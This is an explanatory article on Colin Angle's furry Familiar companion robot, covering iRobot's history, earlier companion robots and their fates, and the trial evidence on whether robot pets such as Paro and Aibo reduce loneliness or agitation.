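# The Familiar, Colin Angle's robot companion

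## Colin Angle's path from iRobot to the Familiar, 1990 to 2026

The Familiar is a furry four-legged robot meant to keep people company at home. Colin Angle, who co-founded iRobot and ran it for more than three decades, unveiled a prototype on 4 May 2026 at *The Wall Street Journal*'s Future of Everything conference in New York. His new company, Familiar Machines & Magic (2026), or FM&M, said in its announcement that this was "not a commercial product launch". In August, BBC Science Focus still gave 2027 as the expected date of sale in *The AI experts behind this adorable robot say it's not a pet* (2026). The name comes from folklore, where a familiar is a creature that attends a witch or magician. FM&M also uses it for the class of robots it hopes to build, and uses "guardian" for the person a Familiar lives with.

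A companion robot is made mainly to keep people company rather than do physical chores. Engineers describe how freely a robot can move by counting its degrees of freedom, the independent directions in which it can move parts of its body. A head that can nod and turn has two, and the Familiar as a whole has 23. Generative AI is software that learns patterns from many examples and produces new material of the same kind, as a chatbot does with text. The Familiar uses a multimodal model, an AI model that takes in several kinds of input, in this case images, sound and language. The model runs on-device, which means on the robot itself rather than on a company's servers.

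FM&M used reinforcement learning to teach the robot to move. In this method, a program scores each attempt at a movement, such as taking a step, and training makes high-scoring movements more likely. Robots now do much of this practice in simulation, where falls can't damage them. *Microduck is a robot built to fall down—and learn new tricks* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes a robot that comes with a simulated twin that learns skills this way. In *The 9 absolute weirdest robots on planet Earth right now* (Taylor, 2026), Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, says robots recover from a stumble "because they've done it a million times in simulation".

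### Artificial creatures and a robot doll

Angle traces the Familiar back to the start of his career. "The first name of iRobot was Artificial Creatures Inc.," he told Koetsier in *Roomba CEO's new home robot*. But Rodney Brooks, the MIT roboticist who started the company with Angle and Helen Greiner, writes in *Rodney Brooks* that it was founded in 1990 as IS Robotics. He lists Artificial Creatures separately, as a 1991 company that later became an iRobot subsidiary. Dinger's company history, *iRobot Corporation*, also gives the original name as IS Robotics and dates the change to iRobot to 2000. Angle's version is probably a simplification, though the subsidiary's name suggests that the interest in lifelike machines is an old one.

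The business was precarious at first. According to Dinger, Angle and Brooks started it on their credit cards from Angle's apartment in Somerville, Massachusetts, and Angle soon became chief executive at 22. Its first product, in 1991, was Genghis, a six-legged walking robot with 34 sensors that Angle had built as a student. The company sold about 60 a year, mostly to universities, for $3,000 each, and paid wages from research grants and government contracts. According to iRobot, the US military contract that led to the PackBot dates from 1998. The PackBot searched the wreckage of the World Trade Center in 2001 and accompanied US troops the following year.

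Alongside this work, the company tried to build a machine that people would respond to emotionally. It showed the toymaker Hasbro a prototype with a face in 1996, but the parts cost far too much for a toy. Cornwell (2000) reported in *Sit, then do the ironing* that a later prototype doll, Bit, cried when it was hungry, wet or irritable, and would not necessarily settle unless its owner did the right thing. Brooks concluded that it was too much like a baby. The first toy company to show interest turned it down.

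Hasbro began funding the research in 1998, and the two companies spent the next two years removing parts from the design. Bit had five motors, but the finished doll, My Real Baby, had only one, which pulled its rubbery face into a smile or a yawn and did not move its arms or legs. Brooks remembered people rejecting a sensor because it cost half a penny. The doll went on sale in the United States in December 2000 at just under $100, with a promise of 15 "human-like emotions". It giggled if a child tickled its feet. Dinger writes that sales were disappointing because the doll could not compete with cheaper, less sophisticated ones, and it left the market.

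Brooks had told Cornwell that a toy was a sensible place to begin because toys do not have to be completely reliable. If the doll fails to notice that someone is bouncing it on a knee, it does no harm, but a household robot that falls down the stairs could be a disaster. More than 25 years later, Angle made a similar case for the Familiar, telling IEEE Spectrum in *iRobot Founder Wants to Put a Robotic Familiar Into Your Home* (2026) that his team had designed it "to motivate forgiveness". But the Familiar is not a toy, and it walks. FM&M has had to think about both clumsy nuzzles and falls onto somebody's foot, which buyers will forgive less readily.

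### The Roomba and the lesson Angle draws from it

iRobot's breakthrough came two years after the doll, with a robot that had no face at all. The Roomba, a disk-shaped vacuum cleaner, went on sale in 2002 for $199. Angle recalled in Xconomy's *The iRobot Q&A* (2012) that the company had set out to sell 15,000 and sold 70,000 in the third quarter of that year. When a buyer for the retailer Brookstone rang and he asked how many more she needed, she replied: "How many can you build?" Revenue from products rose from nearly $7 million in 2002 to $46.9 million in 2003, by Dinger's figures, and total Roomba sales passed one million in 2004. iRobot went public the next year.

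By 2019 iRobot had sold more than 25 million home robots, according to the introduction to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Colin Angle*. The total is now more than 50 million. Koetsier and others count them all as Roombas, but Familiar Machines & Magic gives the figure for all consumer robots, and iRobot also sold machines that wash floors.

Angle's explanation of this success has two parts. One is that a robot has to remain worth more to its owner than it cost. The Roomba, he said in TechRadar's *This is the robot I wanted to build forever*, "found a way to get out of the closet". This was partly by design. Crowe (2026), in *Inside Colin Angle's bid to build companion robots*, mentions scheduling, which lets a vacuum cleaner start at set times without anyone having to remember to run it.

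The other part concerns expectations, which Angle thinks people form from a robot's shape before it has done anything. He told Koetsier that people expect a puck-shaped speaker to talk and play songs, but not to cross the floor and pick up books. If the same device has a human form, they start to wonder whether it has emotions and can clean the room. FM&M therefore chose what Angle calls an "abstract bear". "If I try to make a robot dog, I disappoint," he told Crowe.

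Angle has long been wary of showmanship. In a 2012 Xconomy interview, he said that one of the surprises of his career was how much wider the gap between a demonstration and a product is in robotics than in software. In 2026, FM&M held a launch built around a demonstration and made the same point there.

iRobot's history supports applying part of this lesson to a companion robot. My Real Baby cost half as much as a Roomba and still failed, so a low price was not enough; the doll also had to be worth more to a family than the cheaper doll next to it on the shelf. Roomba owners could look at the carpet to see what the robot had done. A Familiar produces no comparable visible result, so Angle argues from pets instead. He told TechRadar that people stroke their animals for more than an hour a day, so pets have found a lasting role in the home, although "of course, they're not robots". This is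 a reasonable account of what FM&M should aim at, but weak evidence that a machine can achieve it. The Roomba's sales add little to that evidence, since people bought it to clean floors.

The founders also describe success differently. Angle told IEEE Spectrum that the company has failed if guardians don't find themselves "hanging out with it, petting it, and engaging with it". Ira Renfrew, one of his co-founders, told BBC Science Focus that the honest measure is whether a person ends up "more connected to your life", not how much time they spend with the robot. A Familiar that its guardian could not leave alone would meet Angle's standard but might well fail Renfrew's.

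### The failed sale to Amazon

In 2022 Amazon agreed to buy iRobot. The Next Web's *The man who put a Roomba in every home* gives the price as $1.7 billion, while Business Insider's *Roomba inventor Colin Angle made robots useful* (2026) gives it as $1.4 billion. American and European regulators investigated the deal for 18 months, and Amazon withdrew in January 2024. Angle stepped down as chief executive and chairman but, according to iRobot's biography of him, stayed on for a time as a director and senior adviser.

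iRobot filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in December 2025, under the American procedure that lets a company keep trading while a court supervises the restructuring of its debts. The Next Web describes the outcome as a sale of iRobot's assets to a Chinese manufacturer. In fact the manufacturer took the whole company. Shenzhen Picea Robotics already built most of iRobot's products and was also its secured lender. Under the plan, as ElevenFlo sets it out, a Picea company exchanged about $190 million of loans for full ownership, other ordinary creditors got all their money, and the existing shareholders lost their stock. Some of those shareholders had been suing iRobot's management over its turnaround claims. They dropped the case in February because they no longer had standing to bring it, according to Bloomberg Government's *iRobot Shareholders Drop Lawsuit Against Execs After Bankruptcy* (2026).

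iRobot (2026) announced on 23 January that it had left bankruptcy as a private firm, wholly owned by Picea and still based in Bedford, Massachusetts. It has set up a separate American subsidiary, with a board of US citizens, to protect its American customers' data.

Angle blames regulators for iRobot's bankruptcy, which he has called "avoidable". He has said that the Federal Trade Commission, one of the American competition authorities, treated blocked deals "like trophies". The Next Web adds a second cause, that iRobot could not compete with cheaper Chinese vacuum cleaners. The two explanations are compatible, since iRobot would have needed Amazon less if it had been winning on price. But Angle ran iRobot until January 2024, so he is not a neutral judge of how much each cause mattered.

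The Next Web also sees FM&M as a response to that experience, since a robot valued for its behavior should be harder to copy than a vacuum cleaner. That may be right, but Angle told TechRadar that the Familiar uses a mix of the company's own AI models and other firms', and a competitor could presumably get those firms' models too.

### Familiar Machines & Magic

Angle founded FM&M in 2024 with two colleagues from iRobot, Renfrew and Chris Jones, who had been its chief technology officer. Jones now runs research and development, and Renfrew runs people and product. The first public sign of the company came that November, when Hughes (2024) reported in *Former iRobot Founders Creating AI-Powered Home Robots* that Jones had promised "a new kind of home robot in the health and wellness space" in a LinkedIn post. A trademark application from October covered companion robots, among many other things.

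A month later TechCrunch's *iRobot co-founder's new home robot startup hopes to raise $30M* (2024) mentioned that the company was exploring AI-powered "furry pets". In the spring of 2026 Angle told interviewers that what FM&M was doing had been impossible six months before. He must have meant the AI, because the company had been working towards a furry companion for well over a year.

The same TechCrunch report covered FM&M's first known fundraising, which the company disclosed in a Form D, the notice that American companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission when they sell shares privately. FM&M had raised $15 million of a planned $30 million from eight unnamed investors. The headline of TMTPost's *iRobot Co-Founder Colin Angle Raises $30 Million for New Home Robotics Venture* (2024) gave the target as the amount raised. One known backer, the investment firm Data Point Capital,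 listed FM&M on its website. By May 2026 the company had told Business Insider that it had raised $30 million, its original target, but it still would not name the investors.

Some of the money has gone towards hiring people from outside iRobot. Morgan Pope left Disney Research to become FM&M's creative director, and told IEEE Spectrum that he thought the project was feasible for two reasons. First, Disney's two-legged robots had learned to walk over varied ground through reinforcement learning, which showed him that lively movement did not require perfect motors or very expensive hardware. Second, although he is often sceptical of generative AI, he thought it suited the project because it excels at "creating the plausible assumption of intelligence". He was claiming only that it can make a character seem coherent to the person watching.

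Familiar Machines & Magic also lists staff from Boston Dynamics, known for its walking robots, and from Amazon, MIT and the audio companies Bose and Sonos. Its advisers include Boston Dynamics founder Marc Raibert and Cynthia Breazeal, an MIT researcher who built some of the earliest socially expressive robots. Angle described the combination to Koetsier as iRobot's prices, Boston Dynamics' lifelike motion and Disney's animatronic characters, with generative AI as the "magic".

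Angle also has interests in other robot companies, which bear on his comments about the industry. He sits on the board of Boston Dynamics. He told TechRadar that humanoid robots make sense in industry but that it is "going to be a long time before that place is the home". That forecast suits him as a director of Boston Dynamics, and even more as head of FM&M, because it means he would not have to compete with humanoids in the market he wants to enter. But TechRadar's reporter remembers him making a similar forecast years ago, that useful humanoids would not reach the home until 2050.

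His other board seat is at Intuition Robotics, which makes ElliQ, a talking tabletop companion for older people. iRobot's investment arm invested in the company in 2017 (Intuition Robotics, 2017). FM&M also plans to sell to older adults, so the two firms may compete for the same customers. Angle was promoting the Familiar at the expense of a kind of product he also helps oversee when he told Business Insider that a tabletop robot doesn't have "much physical agency".

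## Earlier companion robots and what became of them, 1999 to 2025

Sony's robot dog, Aibo, went on sale on 1 June 1999, more than a year before Hasbro put My Real Baby in American shops. It cost 250,000 yen in Japan and $2,500 in the United States. Aibo could walk, wag its tail, kick a ball and act out six emotions. Sony offered 3,000 in Japan, and they were gone 20 minutes after orders opened, according to Kids Web Japan's *Robotic Dog Expresses Joy, Sorrow* (1999). But sales did not continue at that pace, and Sony had sold only a little over 150,000 by the time it discontinued Aibo in 2006, according to CP24's *Sony discontinues Japan sales of robot puppy ‘aibo’* (2026). By Angle's account, iRobot sold nearly half that many Roombas in one quarter of 2002.

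Sony revived Aibo in January 2018 at 198,000 yen. Buyers also had to pay for a subscription, without which the dog could not learn. Computer & Automation's *Robot dog Aibo ERS-1000* gives the cost as 90,000 yen for three years, nearly half the price of the robot. Sony sold 20,000 in the first six months and has not published a total since. In June 2026 it said it would stop selling the dog in Japan once stocks ran out. Kyodo News' *Sony to end sales of aibo dog robot in Japan* (2026) describes this as part of a "review" of Sony's services. Sony still sells the dog in the United States for more than $3,000. Repairs and the cloud service also continue.

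Paro, a robot baby seal that costs several thousand dollars, has been on sale since 2005. Hospitals and care homes buy more of them than families do. Cosmos' *Pleased to meet you* recounts how Paro's Japanese inventor, Takanori Shibata, built a robot dog, cat and seal and asked people to judge them. People knew dogs and cats too well, and expected purring or games of fetch that the robots could not always manage. Angle makes much the same case for an "abstract bear".

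The American company Ugobe released Pleo, a robotic baby dinosaur, in 2007 for about $350. A reviewer who spent a week with one wrote in Game Developer that it moved around by itself without getting stuck, called out if left alone too long, and drooped its head and tail as if lonely. The battery ran down so fast that the robot came with a spare. Ugobe went bankrupt in 2009.

### Jibo and the home robots that followed

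Cynthia Breazeal, who now advises FM&M, founded the company behind Jibo, a robot 11 inches tall that could swivel and sway but not leave its spot. The company took $3.6 million in advance orders from the public in 2014. Smithsonian Magazine's *Meet the Newest (Robotic) Member of Your Family* described a machine that would remember appointments, recite recipes and take photographs while blinking and tilting its head. Venture capital firms invested $73 million, according to The Robot Report. The first robots, which cost about $900, did not reach customers until September 2017. In November 2018 the company's assets went to an investment firm, SQN Venture Partners.

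Mayfield Robotics, a startup owned by the German engineering company Bosch, took orders for Kuri, a knee-high robot on wheels, at about $700, but abandoned it in the summer of 2018. Anki made Cozmo, a small robot that played games, taught children some programming and had to be fed. It added a newer model, Vector, in 2018. Despite more than $180 million of investment and a cheaper robot, at $250, Anki shut down abruptly in the spring of 2019.

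Amazon, which had far more money than any of these firms, introduced Astro in 2021. It was a robot on wheels with a regular price well above $1,000. *The next generation of home robots will be more capable* (Velazco, 2021) describes its camera on a telescoping neck for watching the house, its tablet face, and its space for carrying small items from room to room. Amazon sold it first to early-access customers at a discount. In 2024 the company dropped a version for businesses, and it still had not put the home model on general sale.

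Embodied aimed Moxie at children who needed practice in conversation and in reading emotions. Embodied's founder, Paolo Pirjanian, had been chief technology officer at iRobot, so the Familiar is not the first companion robot from iRobot's senior engineers. Moxie began shipping in 2021 with more than 10,000 people on the waiting list, according to Fortune (2021). Moxie cost $799 by the end of 2024, when Embodied ran out of money.

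ElliQ, a talking tabletop robot from Intuition Robotics, has been on sale since 2022. The company sells it by subscription and has also placed it with public agencies that look after older people. Paro and ElliQ have therefore both found buyers other than the person who lives with the robot, which none of the failed companies did on a significant scale.

### Why they failed

Anki's closure weakened some people's explanation that Jibo and Kuri had failed because of price, as a roboticist pointed out the same week in *Anki, Jibo, and Kuri*, a guest essay for IEEE Spectrum. Sony's history weakens it further. Sony (2002) announced an Aibo at $599, about a quarter of the original American price, but the company stopped making robot dogs four years later.

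Price matters more when compared with what the robot can do. Another roboticist, writing about Jibo in The Robot Report, had abandoned his own home robots because lowering the cost meant removing so much that a typical user gained little from what was left. This explains the failure of cheap robots, such as My Real Baby, as well as expensive ones.

Jibo's staff thought it lacked a clear use. "We got cute, and we were on the way to useful," Rich Sadowsky, its former head of security and privacy, said in Xconomy's *Jibo’s Last Dance, and the Social Robot’s Hope for the Afterlife*. He also blamed smart speakers, voice-controlled devices from Amazon, Google and Apple that could check a calendar or play music for a fraction of the price. Amazon announced Alexa while Jibo was still in development, and by the time Jibo shipped, its most practical functions were no longer unusual.

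That argument is convincing for Jibo but doesn't explain much else. Cozmo was a toy for playing games, and Sony gave up on the first Aibo years before anyone sold a smart speaker. Astro doesn't fit either argument well. It had a clear enough use, patrolling a house, and it had Alexa built in, yet Amazon did not turn it into an ordinary consumer product. A robot with a clear use also has to be worth more than the simpler devices that already do the same job, and a fixed security camera costs much less than $1,000.

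Jibo and Moxie depended on servers that their makers had to keep paying for long after selling the robots. Subscriptions can cover that cost if enough owners keep paying. For comparison, Crowe reported in 2018 that only 15% of customers were renewing their contracts for Pepper, a humanoid robot from the Japanese company SoftBank. But the reliance on servers is a better explanation for why the robots stopped working than for why the companies failed. Anki closed even though its robot Cozmo ran from an app on the owner's phone.

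The IEEE Spectrum essayist argued against the idea that nobody wants a social robot. The essay compares Jibo, Kuri and Cozmo to the Newton, a handheld computer that Apple launched in 1993 and cancelled in 1998, shortly before Palm succeeded with a very similar device. The essayist had studied under Breazeal and co-founded a social robotics startup that closed after two years, so the verdict was sympathetic, but the essay also offered four specific lessons.

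1. Keeping people interested over the long term is the hardest problem. The robots handled one exchange at a time, and could not pick up yesterday's conversation or cope with two people talking at once.
2. The industry needs artists. Card games and soap operas hold people for years with simple, repetitive structures, so good storytelling might achieve more than extra intelligence.
3. A physical body creates an emotional bond that a voice alone does not. The evidence here is partly anecdotal, including a podcaster who choked up when his Jibo said goodbye.
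4. Design has to come first, and it should consider what surrounds the robot. Amazon's Echo speaker belonged to a large family of services, while the social robots were products on their own.

FM&M has followed some of this advice. It hired Morgan Pope from Disney, and it has built a body for people to touch. It avoids the conversation problem by making a robot that doesn't speak, although Breazeal told Velazco in 2021 that people wanted "longer, more meaningful, more interesting conversations" with these machines. FM&M looks much like its predecessors on the fourth point, since it is a startup with one robot and no larger service to attach it to.

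### How long people keep using a robot at home

Researchers call the fading of interest in a new device the novelty effect, and one of the largest studies of it used Cozmo. Chiara de Jong, a communication scientist, gave the robot to 321 children aged eight and nine for eight weeks and let them use it as much or as little as they liked. She collected questionnaires and usage data from the robots. Most of the children played with Cozmo for the first two weeks, and nearly 30% used it consistently for all eight, according to the University of Amsterdam (2022). The rest stopped or took it out only every few weeks. *Children's Acceptance of a Domestic Social Robot* (2024), the published version, reports that the sharpest fall came between two and four weeks.

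De Jong attributed the decline mainly to competition from other toys and a lack of motivation to play with Cozmo, not to lost novelty. But a child who no longer feels like playing with the robot and picks up a tablet instead is doing more or less what we would expect when novelty wears off.

Adults have stopped using companion robots too. *A phased framework for long-term user acceptance of interactive technology* (de Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk, 2017) reports on 21 participants who had Karotz at home between October 2012 and May 2013. Karotz was a 30-centimetre plastic rabbit that moved its ears, read out the news and weather, and gave reminders. The researchers interviewed all 21 on the day it arrived, 18 after two weeks, 17 after a month, 13 after two months and seven after six months. Some people who missed an interview may still have been using the rabbit, so these figures don't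 give an exact dropout rate. But the researchers write that those who rejected it had left by the two-month interviews, even though participants had a reason to stay, since they could keep their Karotz if they completed the study.

Most participants said the novelty had begun to fade after one month, and it was gone after two. The few who remained at six months had become fond of the robot rabbit. Emotional attachment made up 8% of the experiences they described, compared with 2% or less in every earlier round, and most of them valued the rabbit's sociability above its usefulness.

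The same project placed 70 robots in homes and asked people why they stopped using them. In *Why Do They Refuse to Use My Robot?*, De Graaf, Ben Allouch and Van Dijk (2017) reached a different conclusion: a robot has to be enjoyable and easy to use to win people over at first, but it needs a relevant function to keep them. Both results could hold if only people who find a robot useful keep using it long enough to become attached, but seven people are too few to settle the question.

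People's opinions of the 70 robots fell at first and later recovered. *Long-term evaluation of a social robot in real homes* links the recovery to the mere-exposure effect, the tendency to like things more as they become familiar. Opinions could also have improved because people who disliked the robot dropped out. A more recent home trial, *Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities* (2026), gives some evidence that usefulness helps sustain use. In one family whose pattern of use was fairly typical, use of the main activities held up better than use of extras such as jokes and dances.

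These findings don't apply directly to the Familiar. The children and the Karotz participants had not paid for their robots, and people who have spent a lot of money on one may try harder to like it. Unlike the Familiar, Karotz also could not walk around the home with its owner. Still, the Cozmo results suggest that FM&M can learn very little from two weeks of users' enthusiasm, and even less from a few minutes on a conference stage.

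### What happened to the owners

After Jibo laid off most of its staff, dozens of former employees returned to its Boston offices for a long weekend in the summer of 2018 to decide how the robot should say goodbye. They considered moving its personality onto owners' phones but lacked the resources. They also considered releasing the software so that owners could run Jibo themselves, but Sadowsky objected that owners would then have to protect a device in their home from hackers. They wrote a short speech and a dance that could run from the robot's own memory. Jibo said that its servers would soon shut down, thanked its owner, then tilted back its head and spun around.

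Jibo's farewell went out in early March 2019. *Goodnight, Sweet Bot* describes the robots saying goodbye "en masse", but Sadowsky, who helped organize the work, told Xconomy that perhaps hundreds received the update before the team withdrew it because the decision to switch off the servers was not yet final. Many owners therefore got no goodbye as their robots gradually failed. According to Zeus News' *My Jibo Is Dying and It's Breaking My Heart*, SQN kept the servers on, but updates and repairs had stopped and the servers had begun to malfunction. One child wrote Jibo a letter promising to love it always.

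Moxie's owners had less warning. In December 2024 Embodied announced in its *Closing FAQs* that its lead investor had pulled out of a funding round at the last minute and that the robot would probably stop working within days. The company could not offer refunds, though it hoped to give priority to people who had bought a Moxie in the previous 30 days if it found a buyer. Customers who had borrowed to buy one had to contact their lenders. Embodied supplied a letter to help parents explain the shutdown to their children. In Popular Science's *I love you… goodbye*, Pirjanian said some parents had offered to pay subscriptions "far above" anything the company had considered.

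Embodied had said in the same notice that no local system could replace its servers, but within weeks it released one called OpenMoxie. It let owners run the robot from their own homes if they installed a final update before the company's servers shut down at the end of January 2025. This was close to the option that Jibo's former staff had rejected as unsafe. Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release* made no promises about security and directed anyone who needed help to a Reddit forum. OpenMoxie kept the robot working for parents who could follow the instructions, but it was not much use to others.

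The first Aibos did not depend on such servers, and many kept working for years after Sony lost interest in them. They needed spare parts, however, and Sony ended its repair service in 2014 as these ran short. A-Fun, a repair company founded by the former Sony employee Nobuyuki Norimatsu, took over the work, but the only source of parts was other Aibos. People sent in broken robots, which the staff came to think of as organ donors. In 2015 they held a funeral for 17 of them at Kofuku-ji, a Buddhist temple in Chiba Prefecture, before taking them apart.

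By April 2018 about 800 Aibos had gone through these services, according to National Geographic's *In Japan, a Buddhist Funeral Service for Robot Dogs*. Each robot wore a tag with its name and its owner's name. A-Fun's employees attended in place of the families and set out pliers where a human funeral would have offerings of fruit. White and Katsuno's *Toward an Affective Sense of Life* describes one service in the spring of 2018, with 109 robots on a three-tiered altar draped in white linen. The funerals also made owners more comfortable giving up their dead robots, whose parts kept other Aibos running. The Jakarta Post (2018) quoted a letter from one owner who was relieved that the priest would pray for the robot.

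Sony has set up a scheme that takes back newer Aibos from people who have cancelled their cloud plan and passes them to medical and nursing homes, according to PC Gamer's *Sony Japan is launching a 'foster care program'*.

The Familiar's AI runs on the robot, so if FM&M failed, the robot would not necessarily stop working as quickly as Moxie did when Embodied failed. But a walking robot has many joints that can wear out, and its guardian could well be left without repairs, as Aibo owners were when Sony stopped servicing the robots in 2014.

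### What FM&M says it will do differently

"More failures than successes, right?" Angle said to Crowe about earlier companion robots, before arguing that their makers lacked the tools FM&M now has. He also says the Familiar has a different purpose. Most of the earlier machines offered company or amusement and relied on people coming back for it. FM&M wants the Familiar to use its relationship with its guardian to pursue goals on that person's behalf, such as a steadier routine or less time on a phone, which Angle calls "emotional work". The robot might wait by the door, nudge someone to go outside, or interrupt a late night of scrolling through bad news to suggest a walk.

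This is a sensible response to de Graaf and colleagues' finding that people keep a robot that has a relevant function, but it is less new than it sounds. Jibo was supposed to remember appointments, and Karotz reminded people to put out the trash. The Karotz participants still in the study after two months liked its reminders most, and about half of them had left the study by the last interview.

The Familiar's method is the newer part. It has no screen and doesn't speak, so it has to influence its guardian by walking over and pestering them, as a dog does. A dog has an advantage because it really does need to go out, and the guardian will know that the Familiar doesn't.

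## What trials of robot pets have found about loneliness and dementia

Angle says the Familiar can reduce loneliness, and he thinks touch is part of the reason. He told Crowe that with a physical companion "you get a physiological response that you don't get with a screen". FM&M has not published a trial of the robot. The nearest evidence comes from trials of other robot pets, mainly Sony's dog Aibo and the robot seal Paro. Most of the people in those trials were very old and lived in care homes.

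Researchers usually report how much a robot helped as an effect size, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by how much scores vary from person to person. By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Most researchers measure loneliness with the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a questionnaire whose 20-question version gives scores from 20 to 80.

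### Aibo and Paro in care homes

*Animal-assisted therapy and loneliness in nursing homes* (Banks, Willoughby and Banks, 2008) compared Aibo with a living dog called Sparky. Some residents had half-hour visits from Sparky for about two months, others had visits from Aibo, and a control group had neither. Loneliness fell in both visited groups compared with the control group. *Faux Fido eases loneliness in nursing home residents* (Medical Xpress, 2008) reported no statistical difference between the dog and the robot.

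That result is weaker than it sounds because the groups were tiny. *Trends and Effectiveness of ICT Interventions for the Elderly to Reduce Loneliness* lists 12 people with Aibo, 13 with the dog, Sparky, and 13 with no visits. With groups that small, Sparky could have been much better than Aibo without the difference reaching statistical significance. Reviewers also disagree on whether the researchers assigned people to groups at random. Abbott, Orr and colleagues (2019), in *How do “robopets” impact the health and well‐being of residents*, count the study as a randomised trial, but a later review, *What are the effects of animals on the health and wellbeing*, does not.

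Aibo also stayed in its cradle during the visits, as Abbott and colleagues note, so the trial offers no support for a robot that follows people from room to room. The finding on attachment is a bigger problem for FM&M, which is counting on a bond between robot and guardian. Residents became attached to Aibo, but the strength of their attachment did not predict how much their loneliness fell. Something else seems to have reduced their loneliness, perhaps partly the visits themselves, since the control group had none.

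Robinson, MacDonald and colleagues (2013), in *The psychosocial effects of a companion robot*, made a fairer comparison, because their control group also had company and things to do. They randomly assigned 40 residents of an Auckland care home to either two one-hour sessions a week with Paro or the home's normal activities, such as crafts, bingo and bus trips. After 12 weeks, loneliness had fallen significantly in the Paro group compared with the control group. But staff ran most of the Paro sessions as groups, encouraging residents to pass the seal around and keeping topics ready in case conversation dried up, so some of the benefit may have come from a well-run group discussion.

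Abbott and colleagues combined the Aibo and Paro results and got a reduction in loneliness of 0.51, a medium effect, but it was not statistically significant with so few people. For several years this was the only pooled estimate of the effect of robot pets on loneliness.

### Paro against the same seal switched off

Someone who enjoys a session with Paro may be responding to its behavior, to its fur, or to the person who brought it. *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool* (Moyle, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes a trial designed to separate these possibilities, with 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. The researchers randomized whole homes rather than individual residents, so that people in one group would not come across another group's seal. Nine homes used Paro, ten used a plush toy, and nine continued their usual care.

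The plush toy was Paro with its robotic features disabled, so it looked and felt the same. Three afternoons a week for ten weeks, a research assistant handed over the seal with the same short script, left the person alone with it for 15 minutes, and came back to collect it. Comparing the working seal with the disabled one therefore measures the effect of the robotics, while comparing the disabled seal with usual care measures the combined effect of having something soft to hold and being visited.

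The main effect of Paro's robotics was to hold people's attention. Participants looked at the working Paro more than at the toy, with an effect size of 0.61, and talked to it somewhat more (0.29). After ten weeks, mood and agitation did not differ significantly between the Paro and toy groups. Compared with usual care, Paro increased visible pleasure (0.20) and reduced agitation (0.12), but both effects were small, and the agitation result appeared only in coded video. The care staff's questionnaire showed no difference between any of the groups, although many staff left it incomplete.

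Pleasure in the toy group fell between that in the other two groups, and the trial could not distinguish it from either, so these results do not prove that a toy is as good as a robot. Still, Moyle and colleagues concluded that a soft toy may be an effective choice where money is short. *Implementing Affordable Socially Assistive Pet Robots in Care Homes* puts the cost of a Paro at about £5,000, far more than a soft toy.

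The trial also shows the novelty effect unusually clearly. In the first week, Paro gave participants more pleasure than usual care did, with an effect size of 0.78, close to a large effect. This fell to 0.60 by week five and 0.35 by week ten. Paro also produced more pleasure than the toy in the first week, but the difference was no longer significant by week five. Five weeks after the sessions ended, no benefit remained. The researchers suggested that longer or more frequent sessions might have had different results, a possibility relevant to a robot that would be in the home all day.

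Some participants became angrier when Paro was around. In the videos, the causes included Paro interrupting what they were doing, other residents repeatedly handling it, and the assistant taking it away. FM&M wants the Familiar to interrupt people on purpose, so the company should take even this small effect seriously.

Moyle and colleagues did not measure loneliness, and most of their participants had severe dementia. A healthy adult probably would not get much comfort from a robot seal with its robotics turned off, so the robotics might matter more to the Familiar's guardians than they did to these participants. But a trial with guardians would need the same comparison between a working robot and a disabled one, because a furry robot can please people for reasons that have nothing to do with its AI.

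### Reviews and trials from 2025 and 2026

Recent reviews disagree about how well robots work, partly because they count different things as robots. *Wired for companionship* (Mehrabi and Ghezelbash, 2025) combined 19 studies of 1,083 older people and found that social robots reduced loneliness by 0.59. Its definition of a social robot included Amazon's Alexa. The effect was about 0.4 larger in nursing homes and similar facilities than in people's homes, which the researchers suggest is because residents have more unmet need for company.

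That explanation is plausible, but the studies also differed in design. Only one of the six studies in private homes had a control group, compared with seven of the other 13. Studies with a control group reported larger effects on average (0.88 against 0.40), so the gap between settings may partly reflect study design. Results also varied widely among the controlled studies. A Turkish hospital study of a robotic cat, with 18 patients in each group, found a much larger effect than most of the others.

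Mehrabi and Ghezelbash found signs that small studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished, which would make the average effect look too big. They caution against reading too much into this, because a robot meant to reduce loneliness is unlikely to increase it much. But that does not explain missing studies in which the robot made no difference.

Another 2025 review, *Digital bridges to social connection*, found an even larger reduction from robot pets, at 1.17, with a plausible range of 0.11 to 2.24. This estimate came from two studies in long-term care, one of a robotic cat and one of a robotic seal. One of them still found an effect at four months, which is more encouraging than Moyle and colleagues' follow-up, but it is a single study.

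Kim and Jeon (2026), in *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, were stricter and accepted only randomized trials. They found 34, with 2,476 adults and children in 17 countries. They did not pool results for loneliness. Of the seven outcomes they did pool, only neuropsychiatric symptoms, such as the behavioral and psychological symptoms of dementia, improved significantly (0.44). That result lost significance in five of the six reanalyses that each left out one trial. For all seven outcomes, the range of effects they would expect in a new setting included the possibility of no benefit. They concluded that the evidence does not yet support routine clinical use.

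Abbott and colleagues estimated in 2019 that Paro reduced agitation by 0.32, and called this significant. Kim and Jeon got the same figure for a wider set of robots, but they used a more cautious method for estimating uncertainty when there are few trials, and the result was not significant. Paro may well calm some people with dementia, but the evidence is weaker than the 2019 review suggested.

More trials of the usual kind may not settle whether robot pets help. In *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* (2026), researchers in Japan compared one and three hours a week with Paro over a month in 12 dementia-care units. They left out an untreated group because so many studies already supported Paro. The trial can therefore show whether more time with the seal is better than less, but it can't show whether using the seal is better than not using it.

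### Robots in people's own homes

The most striking claim about loneliness at home comes from the New York State Office for the Aging, which supplies older residents with ElliQ, a talking tabletop robot. The office announced in 2023 that ElliQ had reduced loneliness by 95%. That figure is probably the share of users who said they felt less lonely, which is much weaker than saying that loneliness almost disappeared.

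Users' own reports are still useful, because only they can report how lonely they feel. But without a control group, we can't tell how much of the change the robot caused. People tend to join a loneliness program when they feel especially bad, and many would feel somewhat better a few months later anyway. Those who dislike the robot may send it back and never answer the survey, while others may answer favorably to be polite about a gift. Contact with the state agency that enrolls them and checks on them could also make people feel less alone.

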